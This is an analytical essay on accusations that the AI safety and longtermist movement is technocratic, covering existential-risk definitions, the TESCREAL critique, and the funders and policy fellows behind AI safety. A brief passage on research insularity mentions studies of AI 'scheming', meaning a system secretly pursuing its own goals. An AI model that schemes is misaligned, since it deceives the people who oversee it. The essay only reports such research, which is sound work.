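# Charges that the AI safety and longtermist movement is technocratic

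## The movement and what the charge means

The AI safety and longtermist movement is a loose collection of researchers, campaigners and donors who want to prevent catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Many of them think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the most serious of these dangers. The movement grew out of a few academic papers in the early 2000s. It now has research institutes, think-tanks and wealthy backers, and some governments listen to it. Critics call it technocratic, objecting that unelected experts and the people who pay them are gaining influence over decisions that belong to everyone.

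Two papers made the objection well known. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the field from inside it. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They republished the text in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. In the same year, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on TESCREAL, their acronym for a bundle of seven ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. The paper criticises the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

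### Who belongs to the movement

Existential risk studies, the academic part of the movement, covers human extinction and global catastrophe. According to Cremer and Kemp, its scholars try to identify the risks, trace their causes, work out what is ethically at stake, and find ways to prevent them. The risks range from engineered pandemics and nuclear war to asteroids and volcanoes, so plenty of the work has nothing to do with AI.

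Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It is one of the main sources of money for AI safety. But many effective altruists give to malaria prevention or animal welfare and have no particular view about the far future.

Longtermism is the philosophical view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding priority in many choices. A strong longtermist with a fixed budget may have to prefer a small reduction in the risk of extinction to a programme that saves a great many people now.

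The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some came to it through longtermism. Others are engineers who worry about the systems they work on. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can be alarmed by it without accepting any theory about distant generations.

Critics tend to treat these groups as one because their members often overlap. But the groups don't all hold the same beliefs, and an argument that weakens the case for strong longtermism may not affect most of AI safety. The critics Cremer and Kemp are themselves existential risk scholars who think the field is worth having and want to change how it works.

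### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its founding definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as horrible but "endurable" rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

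In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition so that an existential risk threatened either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early or to ruin for good most of its "potential for desirable future development". He also listed four ways to fail, all defined relative to what he called technological maturity, roughly the highest attainable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity. It might survive but never reach it, because civilisation collapses for good or stops advancing. It might reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and then come to ruin before making use of it.

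Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent dystopia or a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovered. Ord does not include technological maturity in his definition, and he leaves open what the potential consists of.

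Under all of these definitions, existential catastrophe differs from human extinction. A catastrophe can be existential even if nobody dies. Cremer and Kemp give the example of people who live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, which is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 typology. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without an existential catastrophe, if the species gave way to successors who carried its potential further.

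There are reasons for defining the term this way rather than tying it to a species or a planet. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves imagines that Earth becomes uninhabitable but humans, or successors like them in the relevant ways, live equally well elsewhere. Greaves thinks it would be odd to call that an existential catastrophe, because physical location has no moral importance in itself. But anyone who uses the broader concept has to say which futures are good enough. Nearly everyone can agree that extinction would be terrible, while far fewer would agree that a permanent end to technological progress belongs in the same category.

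Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting this as the chance of extinction.

### A worked example of expected value

Longtermists often defend their priorities by calculating expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, as a low-end estimate of how many people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction but never leaves Earth. A constant population of a billion, with each person living a hundred years, would reach that total in a billion years.

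Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point. As a probability that is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected gain is:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. Bostrom has used much larger inputs. In a passage that Cremer and Kemp report, he assumes a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future people and values cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives. Those inputs give 10³² lives, a trillion times more than he states, but his conclusion is the same because either figure far exceeds the good anyone could do for people alive today.

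The result depends on several assumptions, and the most important is moral. About eight billion people are alive now, and the same 10⁻⁸ reduction is worth about 80 of their lives. The rest of the 100 million are lives of people who do not exist yet. Including them means counting the loss of a possible future life as equal to the loss of an actual one. Total utilitarians do this because they hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it. Someone who thinks that people who never come to exist lose nothing would count only the 80.

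The calculation also assumes that humanity will stay safe for a very long time once it is past the present danger. If a one-in-six risk of extinction instead returned every century, humanity would last about six centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes six billion future people, and the project would be worth about 60 lives. To get the answer of 100 million, one has to believe that today's risks are unusually high and that later ones will be close to zero.

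Nobody can measure a change in risk as small as 10⁻⁸. If the true figure is 10⁻¹², the 100 million lives saved shrink to 10,000. If the project backfires and raises the risk by 10⁻⁸, the same arithmetic gives 100 million lives lost, a disaster on the scale of a world war. Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers of this kind can make a guess look like a measurement.

Finally, one has to accept that it is right to maximise expected value even when the probabilities are minute. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates the difficulty. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet maximises expected value. Some philosophers accept such conclusions. Cremer and Kemp grant that there are good reasons to do so, but they know of no practical and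 consistent way to deal with the problem.

People in the field usually answer that the danger from AGI is not minute. If they are right, the case for AI safety does not need 10¹⁶ future people, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million people now living. This argument rests on contested estimates of how dangerous AI is, which Cremer and Kemp doubt, but it does not require an unusual view about the value of future people. Critics are therefore right that some of the movement's priorities depend on an exotic moral theory, but this argument for AI safety does not.

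### Technocracy, epistocracy and expert advice

Technocracy is rule, or decisive influence over public decisions, by people who hold their positions because of expertise rather than election. An independent central bank is a mild and familiar example, in which unelected economists set interest rates under a mandate that the legislature wrote and can change.

Epistocracy gives more political power to those it judges more knowledgeable. The classic example is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. An epistocracy may still hold elections, whereas a technocracy may leave every citizen's vote equal but make the important decisions outside elections. The complaint against the AI safety movement is about influence, not voting rights, so "technocracy" is the closer word.

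Governments can take expert advice without being technocratic. They routinely consult epidemiologists and bridge engineers, and refusing to do so would not make them more democratic. The distinction depends on how much choice the advice leaves them. A researcher might tell a minister that a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The researcher is only advising if the minister can ask for a second opinion, or decide that the benefits outweigh the danger, and answer to voters for the choice. If the researcher's institute also draws up the list of risks the ministry will study and the list of possible laws, it is setting the agenda. If the law lets the institute block the model's release on its own judgement, the institute has the power to decide.

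Agenda-setting is the hard case because the minister still signs the order but may never hear about the options that someone left out. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the claim, from the special journal issue in which Gebru and Torres's paper appeared, that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power". This is true, but it applies to every successful campaign, including those of the movement's critics. Influence over the agenda starts to look technocratic when elected officials have no competing source of expertise and the public cannot easily find out who framed the question.

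The critics Cremer and Kemp call the field "decidedly elitist", but they never use the word "technocratic". They also say it is "undemocratic" to tie a subject that concerns all of humanity to the beliefs of a small and powerful minority. They take their definition of "elite" from the political theorist Hélène Landemore: a group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce, and that has been granted decision-making powers. The field plainly meets the first condition, as would any profession, but whether it meets the second is disputed.

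Cremer and Kemp anticipate the objection that existential risk scholars are not decision-makers, and answer that the scholars are "rapidly and intentionally growing in influence". Their examples are a mention of existential risks in a report by the UN Secretary-General, a reference to Ord by Boris Johnson when he was British prime minister, and a think-tank that passes the scholars' policy advice to the UK government. These are good examples of advising and perhaps of agenda-setting, but the scholars don't hold the power to decide in any of them.

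Gebru and Torres write about power more directly. Their summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the project page at Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes systems that "centralize power" and people who use the language of safety "to evade accountability". It doesn't use the word "technocratic" either. Their target in that summary is the movement to build AGI, which is distinct from the movement to make AI safe, even if some people belong to both. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) later applies the argument to the AI safety movement itself and to its intellectual roots. It therefore matters whom the charge accuses, because a company that builds AGI and a researcher who wants to stop that company could both face it, for quite different conduct.

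### Three claims inside the charge

The charge of technocracy combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One version of the charge is that the movement's goals reflect a minority's values. Cremer and Kemp say this of what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, and Gebru and Torres make a harsher version of the claim about TESCREAL. Evidence about what other people want from the future can help test this charge. Unusual values are not technocratic in themselves, since abolitionists and vegetarians also started out as minorities. They become a democratic problem when they shape public decisions before the public has had a chance to weigh them.

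Critics also claim that a few donors and insiders steer the movement and, through it, public policy. This could be true even if everyone shared the movement's values. The relevant evidence includes grants, appointments and professional ties, along with any sign that they changed what researchers concluded or what governments did.

The remaining claim is that the movement's sense of emergency favours rule without consent. If extinction is at stake, almost any measure can seem proportionate, including secrecy, surveillance and the suspension of normal politics. Cremer and Kemp treat this as a "response risk", the danger that a measure taken against a risk itself does serious harm. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that stories about the dangers of AGI are presented as safeguards but also help to justify leaving control of the technology to a few. This claim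 is mostly about what might happen, so the evidence for it has to come from measures scholars have proposed and from how governments behaved in earlier emergencies.

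## Whether the movement's goals reflect a minority's values

### The techno-utopian approach

Anyone who studies existential risk needs some idea of which futures would count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp think the founders of the field took theirs from an outlook that few people share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

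Transhumanists value ways of living beyond present human limits. They imagine modified humans, cyborgs or digital minds who live far longer and more happily than anyone today. Total utilitarians have reason to want enormous numbers of these beings, and strong longtermists will often put securing such a future first. Someone who holds all three beliefs will see it as a catastrophe if humanity never becomes advanced enough to create those lives.

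This explains why Bostrom's typology counts even a fair society that lasts a billion years as a failure if its technology stops at a plateau. The numbers suggest why a total utilitarian would agree. Against the 10¹⁶ future lives possible on Earth, Cremer and Kemp set Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if humanity spreads between the stars. The billion-year society would achieve this share of the possible total:

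10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 10⁻⁴²

Extinction tomorrow would achieve none of it, and on this scale the difference is too small to matter.

Bostrom could reply that two outcomes can belong in the same category without being equally bad. The plateau also has to be permanent, so a society that could still change its mind has not failed. But he wrote that permanently preventing the transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. Many people would say a society is entitled to make that choice.

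Cremer and Kemp say most people alive do not hold these views. They are probably right, but they had little evidence about the public. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Total utilitarians are only part of that group. But philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, so a field that adopted a rival theory would probably be following a minority too.

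Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Because the survey covered only people who had joined the association, it doesn't show how many others would welcome a much longer life or a better memory, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows. They also point to two studies of ordinary people's intuitions about the value of future people, by Caviola and colleagues and by Schubert and colleagues. In both, the answers depended on context or framing.

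Cremer and Kemp worry that nobody knows which moral theory is right, and that relying on one rare view is risky when the results affect everyone. They do not claim that an unpopular theory must be false.

### Ord's attempt at a neutral definition

Ord tried to avoid building a particular goal into his definition. He treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, and leaves the choice among them for later. He proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which the risks are very low, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what future to aim for.

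Cremer and Kemp object that this gets the order wrong. If an existential risk is a threat to humanity's potential, nobody can list all the risks, or know when they are low enough, before deciding what that potential is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. A techno-utopian has an obvious reason to agree, but someone who cares most about freedom, equality or virtue may not, and they complain that Ord never explains why such a person should. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because he states his transhumanist values openly and a reader can reject them.

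The objection applies to some of the risks on Ord's list but not others. An asteroid that kills everyone removes every future that anyone might want, which people can recognize without a Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp accept this. The objection applies when protecting one good future means giving up another. A transhumanist may regard slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while other people regard faster progress as the threat. Telling them to keep every option open doesn't resolve the disagreement, because slowing progress and speeding it up each close some options.

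Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the subject in two. Scientists would study what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, without first agreeing on the ideal future. Philosophers would separately study whether and why extinction is bad and which forms of society are worth having, and could start with dystopias that almost every moral theory rejects. This is sensible, and it would make a figure like Ord's one in six much harder to misread. Policy would still depend on values, because a minister with a good estimate of the risk would have to decide what to sacrifice to reduce it. Cremer and Kemp accept that this decision needs ethical debate.

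### How much of the field the argument covers

Perhaps few people in the field hold every techno-utopian view. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this by calling the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real thinkers match to different degrees. They compare it to capitalism, which varies from country to country. The model describes the famous books fairly, but it does not show how many researchers want a posthuman future. Cremer and Kemp note that Bostrom's two founding papers had a combined 1,046 citations in May 2021, against 24 for a rival framework by Liu and colleagues. But citations measure attention rather than agreement, and Cremer and Kemp themselves cite Bostrom to criticise him.

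Many more people oppose extinction than hold techno-utopian views. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Many people work on AI risk for a similar reason. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), an essay in *Asterisk*, points out that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it very soon. Some of them deny that a larger but worse-off population can be better than a smaller, happier one.

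Values still affect how much a society should give up for safety. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the delay saves eight million lives in expectation, but holding up new medicines could cause more deaths than that. If 10¹⁶ future people count as well, the delay saves ten trillion lives in expectation, and the deaths from delayed medicines are negligible by comparison. A longtermist government might therefore impose a delay that a government concerned only with its living citizens would refuse. In such a decision, a minority's values could override everyone else's, even though both governments want to avoid extinction.

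### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres make a more hostile argument about some of the same ideas. In a 2024 paper for *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet studies journal *First Monday*, they ask why anyone wants to build AGI at all. According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they read what leading figures in the movement to build AGI had written, used investigative reporting on projects and money, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. This is a good way to study founders and funders, but it can't show how many engineers share the founders' beliefs. Gebru and Torres accept that some people working on AGI do not.

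The dates in this table come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Main idea | Beginnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | Julian Huxley's writing of 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, life and free markets should expand without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
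| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and transform the world | The word dates from 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should find and fund the ways of doing the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
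| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle to eugenics, the project of improving the human stock through heredity. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. In what Gebru and Torres call the first wave, eugenicists encouraged people with favoured traits to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Its supporters treat enhancement as a personal choice and say they have nothing to do with the earlier movement's prejudices. Gebru and Torres doubt that the two waves are so separate. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British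 Eugenics Society in 1959.

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies share an ancestry in eugenics and many of the same followers. They also share a vision of the future in which AGI will either solve every problem or end humanity. Gebru and Torres find the old eugenicists' prejudices in the community as well, including in 1996 messages on an Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Cremer described a later example, an internal effective altruist scoring system that deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. Finally, the bundle has very rich supporters and great influence in the technology industry.

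Globaia also lists Bostrom's mention of "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children. He included it among the existential risks in his 2002 paper, though he thought evolution was too slow for it to matter.

Gebru and Torres then turn to AI companies. They argue that people who prize intelligence above all want a machine with as much of it as possible, able to take on any task, and that such a machine has no defined purpose. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use, so Gebru and Torres conclude in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Globaia reports their example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for summarising papers, solving maths problems and more. Users produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with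 it, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

General systems also need huge amounts of data and computing power, which favours the biggest companies. Gebru and Torres report that investors walked away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete. But the two companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

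Gebru and Torres argue that companies avoid accountability for such harms by describing a program as if it were a thinking being, which shifts attention from the firm to the machine. They say companies also distract from the harm they do now by calling themselves "AI safety" organisations and talking about saving humanity. They cite a *Time* report that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

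### Whether ancestry can discredit an idea

An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. Galton also pioneered the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and using them does not make anyone a eugenicist. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the genealogical method to the critics, tracing their rhetoric to theological and ideological arguments of the early and mid twentieth century. If origins were enough to discredit a view, they would discredit the critics' views as well as the movement's.

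The movement's origins are also more varied than the acronym suggests. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the movement's roots. Scientists evidently didn't need transhumanism to want machines capable of the most advanced human thought, since the 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI already had that goal, two years before Huxley's essay and three decades before the Extropy Institute.

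History can give people a reason to look for an old prejudice in a new movement, but they still need evidence that it exists there. A few leaders' remarks and one scoring system are worrying evidence about those leaders and that system, but they cannot show what most people in a large movement think.

Gebru has another argument that doesn't depend on history. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* reports a talk in which Gebru called transhumanism inherently discriminatory, because anyone who defines an enhanced human creates a hierarchy of people. A transhumanist could answer that doctors prefer sight to blindness without ranking the sighted above the blind. Some disabled people would reject that answer. The public could usefully debate this disagreement about values.

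### Whether one label fits builders and opponents

The TESCREAL label covers people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and argues for an indefinite pause in AI research. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who push for delay will be responsible for the deaths of those AI could have saved.

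Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. He compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan says that Torres rarely separates the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist, for example, may find the arguments about AI convincing and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

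Other critics of the label come from outside effective altruism. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who want a left-wing futurism, compared it to a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They returned to the subject in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are We Living in Fast Times?* *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which itself criticises how people talk about AGI, warns that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said on another podcast, "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

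In a May 2026 Religion News Service article, the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't answer the complaint about history.

Torres has a better reply to the complaint about lumping people together. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres traces enthusiasts and "doomers" to common origins, and notes that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. DAIR quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, an online defence of the label, makes the same point with an imagined conversation. One speaker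 would accept artificial minds replacing humanity as long as those minds were conscious. Another says consciousness is not enough, but doesn't question that artificial minds should fill the cosmos.

Shared assumptions are a good reason to group people under one label in a history of ideas, but a poor reason to blame them all for the same conduct. Gebru and Torres's criticism is stronger when applied to people who both warn about AI and build it. Elon Musk, for example, signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and founded the AI company xAI three months later.

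The critics may hold minority values too. Brennan quotes Torres's call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and argues that a real halt would be terrible for poor people and for anyone who depends on medical technology, though Brennan allows that Torres may mean something milder. There is no more evidence that the public wants the future Torres calls for than that it wants the techno-utopian one.

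### Accountability without the genealogy

The argument about accountability is sound even without the history of eugenics. *Position: Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) objects to AGI as a goal, warning that talk of it creates an illusion of consensus, encourages people to presume that the goal is value-neutral, and makes it normal to exclude others from choosing goals. The paper recommends that researchers set more specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in setting them. These arguments don't depend on any view about Huxley. Similarly, a company that underpays its data workers should be held accountable whatever its founders believe about posthumans.

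Gebru and Torres's accusation of evasion is mainly about companies, though. It does not fit a researcher who uses the language of safety to call for laws requiring outside audits of AI companies, because that researcher is trying to make the companies more accountable.

Brennan thinks the disagreement is mainly about facts, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human extinction within 30 years. Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy hardly matters, because the value of future people affects how long a delay is worth accepting. But the facts do matter, and they have changed since both papers appeared.

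Cremer and Kemp wrote that the case for AI risk relied on assumptions about "a system that has never been built". They complained that the field put AI ahead of climate change, for which there was far more data. Gebru and Torres treated AGI as an undefined goal that earlier researchers had failed to reach. General-purpose systems do exist in 2026. Companies sell ones that write software, do research-level mathematics and carry out long tasks on their own, though people still argue about whether to call them AGI.

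It is therefore harder to argue that only a techno-utopian would take the danger seriously. Researchers can study how a capable system behaves when it has a long task and little supervision, and anyone can find the results worrying without having a view on space settlement. Researchers still have to infer whether such a system could cause extinction.

The argument that nobody can appropriately test general systems also needs revising, because developers and outside evaluators do test them for particular dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. But no set of tests covers everything users might ask a general system to do. Gebru and Torres's point about scope is more pressing than it was in 2024, because it now applies to products that a great many people rely on.

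## Funders, advisers and a close-knit research community

Critics argue that a few donors steer AI policy, and ultimately law, through the research they fund. In their account, donors decide which problems deserve study, their grants pay for careers and institutes, and people from those institutes advise governments. There is plenty of evidence that donors shape the research, but much less that they have changed the law.

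### Where the money comes from

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

The field already depended on a few very rich donors when Cremer and Kemp published their paper in 2021. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and another $42 million in 2021. That year Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $650 million to the Future of Life Institute, as the philosopher Alice Crary notes in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). Crary's earlier article *The toxic ideology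 of longtermism* cites two estimates of the total pledged to effective altruism across all its causes: $46 billion in 2021 and a more cautious $30 billion in 2022.

Grants for AI safety have since grown very fast. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed more in August alone than in all of 2025.

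Outsiders have trouble checking such totals. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put Coefficient's grants for "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024, while Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. The counts probably cover different programmes, and some grants are not public. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list, was compiled from published grants without knowledge of how much the nonpublic ones came to.

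New donors are arriving, but this need not mean more people making the decisions, because Coefficient Giving advises dozens of the other funders. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. A Coefficient job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years.

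According to the job advertisement, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

Besides choosing among applications, grantmakers look for gaps in the field, outline an organisation that could fill one, and recruit somebody to run it. One project they want is a scorecard for AI companies. Donors therefore choose topics, which Coefficient presents as a strength of its work. A funder that chooses a topic does not thereby choose the findings. But Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and few other donors could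 replace a grant of that size. A Coefficient grantmaker acknowledged in the comments under the advertisement that some grantees are looking for other funders and that money from other sources is scarcer.

### How closed the research community is

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and existential risk scholars had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography of how the community organises itself.

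Ahmed and colleagues looked at four sites. Princeton CITP, the university technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, lists them as online community-building, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Community-building covers web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

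The sites could reinforce one another. A forecast that AGI is close makes a career in safety seem urgent, and a prize draws newcomers to questions its sponsors chose. Many professions recruit in similar ways, though. Medical students also join societies, read the same textbooks and compete for prizes.

Ahmed told Tech Policy Press in the interview that some computer science professors took grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to free themselves from teaching. They treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideological project behind it. Ahmed had also seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's connection to effective altruism. Readers need to know about such connections to judge a paper or policy proposal.

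Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into the two fields, then mapped who wrote with whom. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, who include many of the movement's critics.

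By this measure, the critics' field is almost as closed. The two fields also overlap more than the overall figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had published work matching keywords from both. But the study excluded preprints and forum posts, where the most insular safety researchers are likely to publish. It also counted anyone working on technical problems such as robustness as a safety researcher, even if they had no connection to effective altruism.

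Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers at the movement's core who share offices, friends and partners with the people who fund them or who build the AI they study. Paul Christiano, for instance, worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Even so, a minister who wanted a second opinion could easily end up asking a former colleague of the first adviser.

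Insularity can also distort the research. Transformer quotes critics of work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They feared that a small, overlapping group of authors who were already worried about AI would read too much into their results. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the enthusiasm about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.

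There are also good reasons to work this way. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Reviewers in computer science are so overworked that some have ChatGPT do their reviews. The researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Insularity was among the experts' own main complaints about the field.

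*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge the results. This would help more with research, where another laboratory can repeat an experiment, than with policy advice given to senators in private, which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

### Policy fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology experts who work in Congress, federal agencies and think-tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of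 Science funds congressional fellows too.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. They were the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, on AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a government licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

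Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because fellows were working on laws in which their funder had an interest. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in one of them, Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

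Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that licences would cost companies like OpenAI and Anthropic the most and so help smaller rivals. Many experts disputed this. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the institute does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

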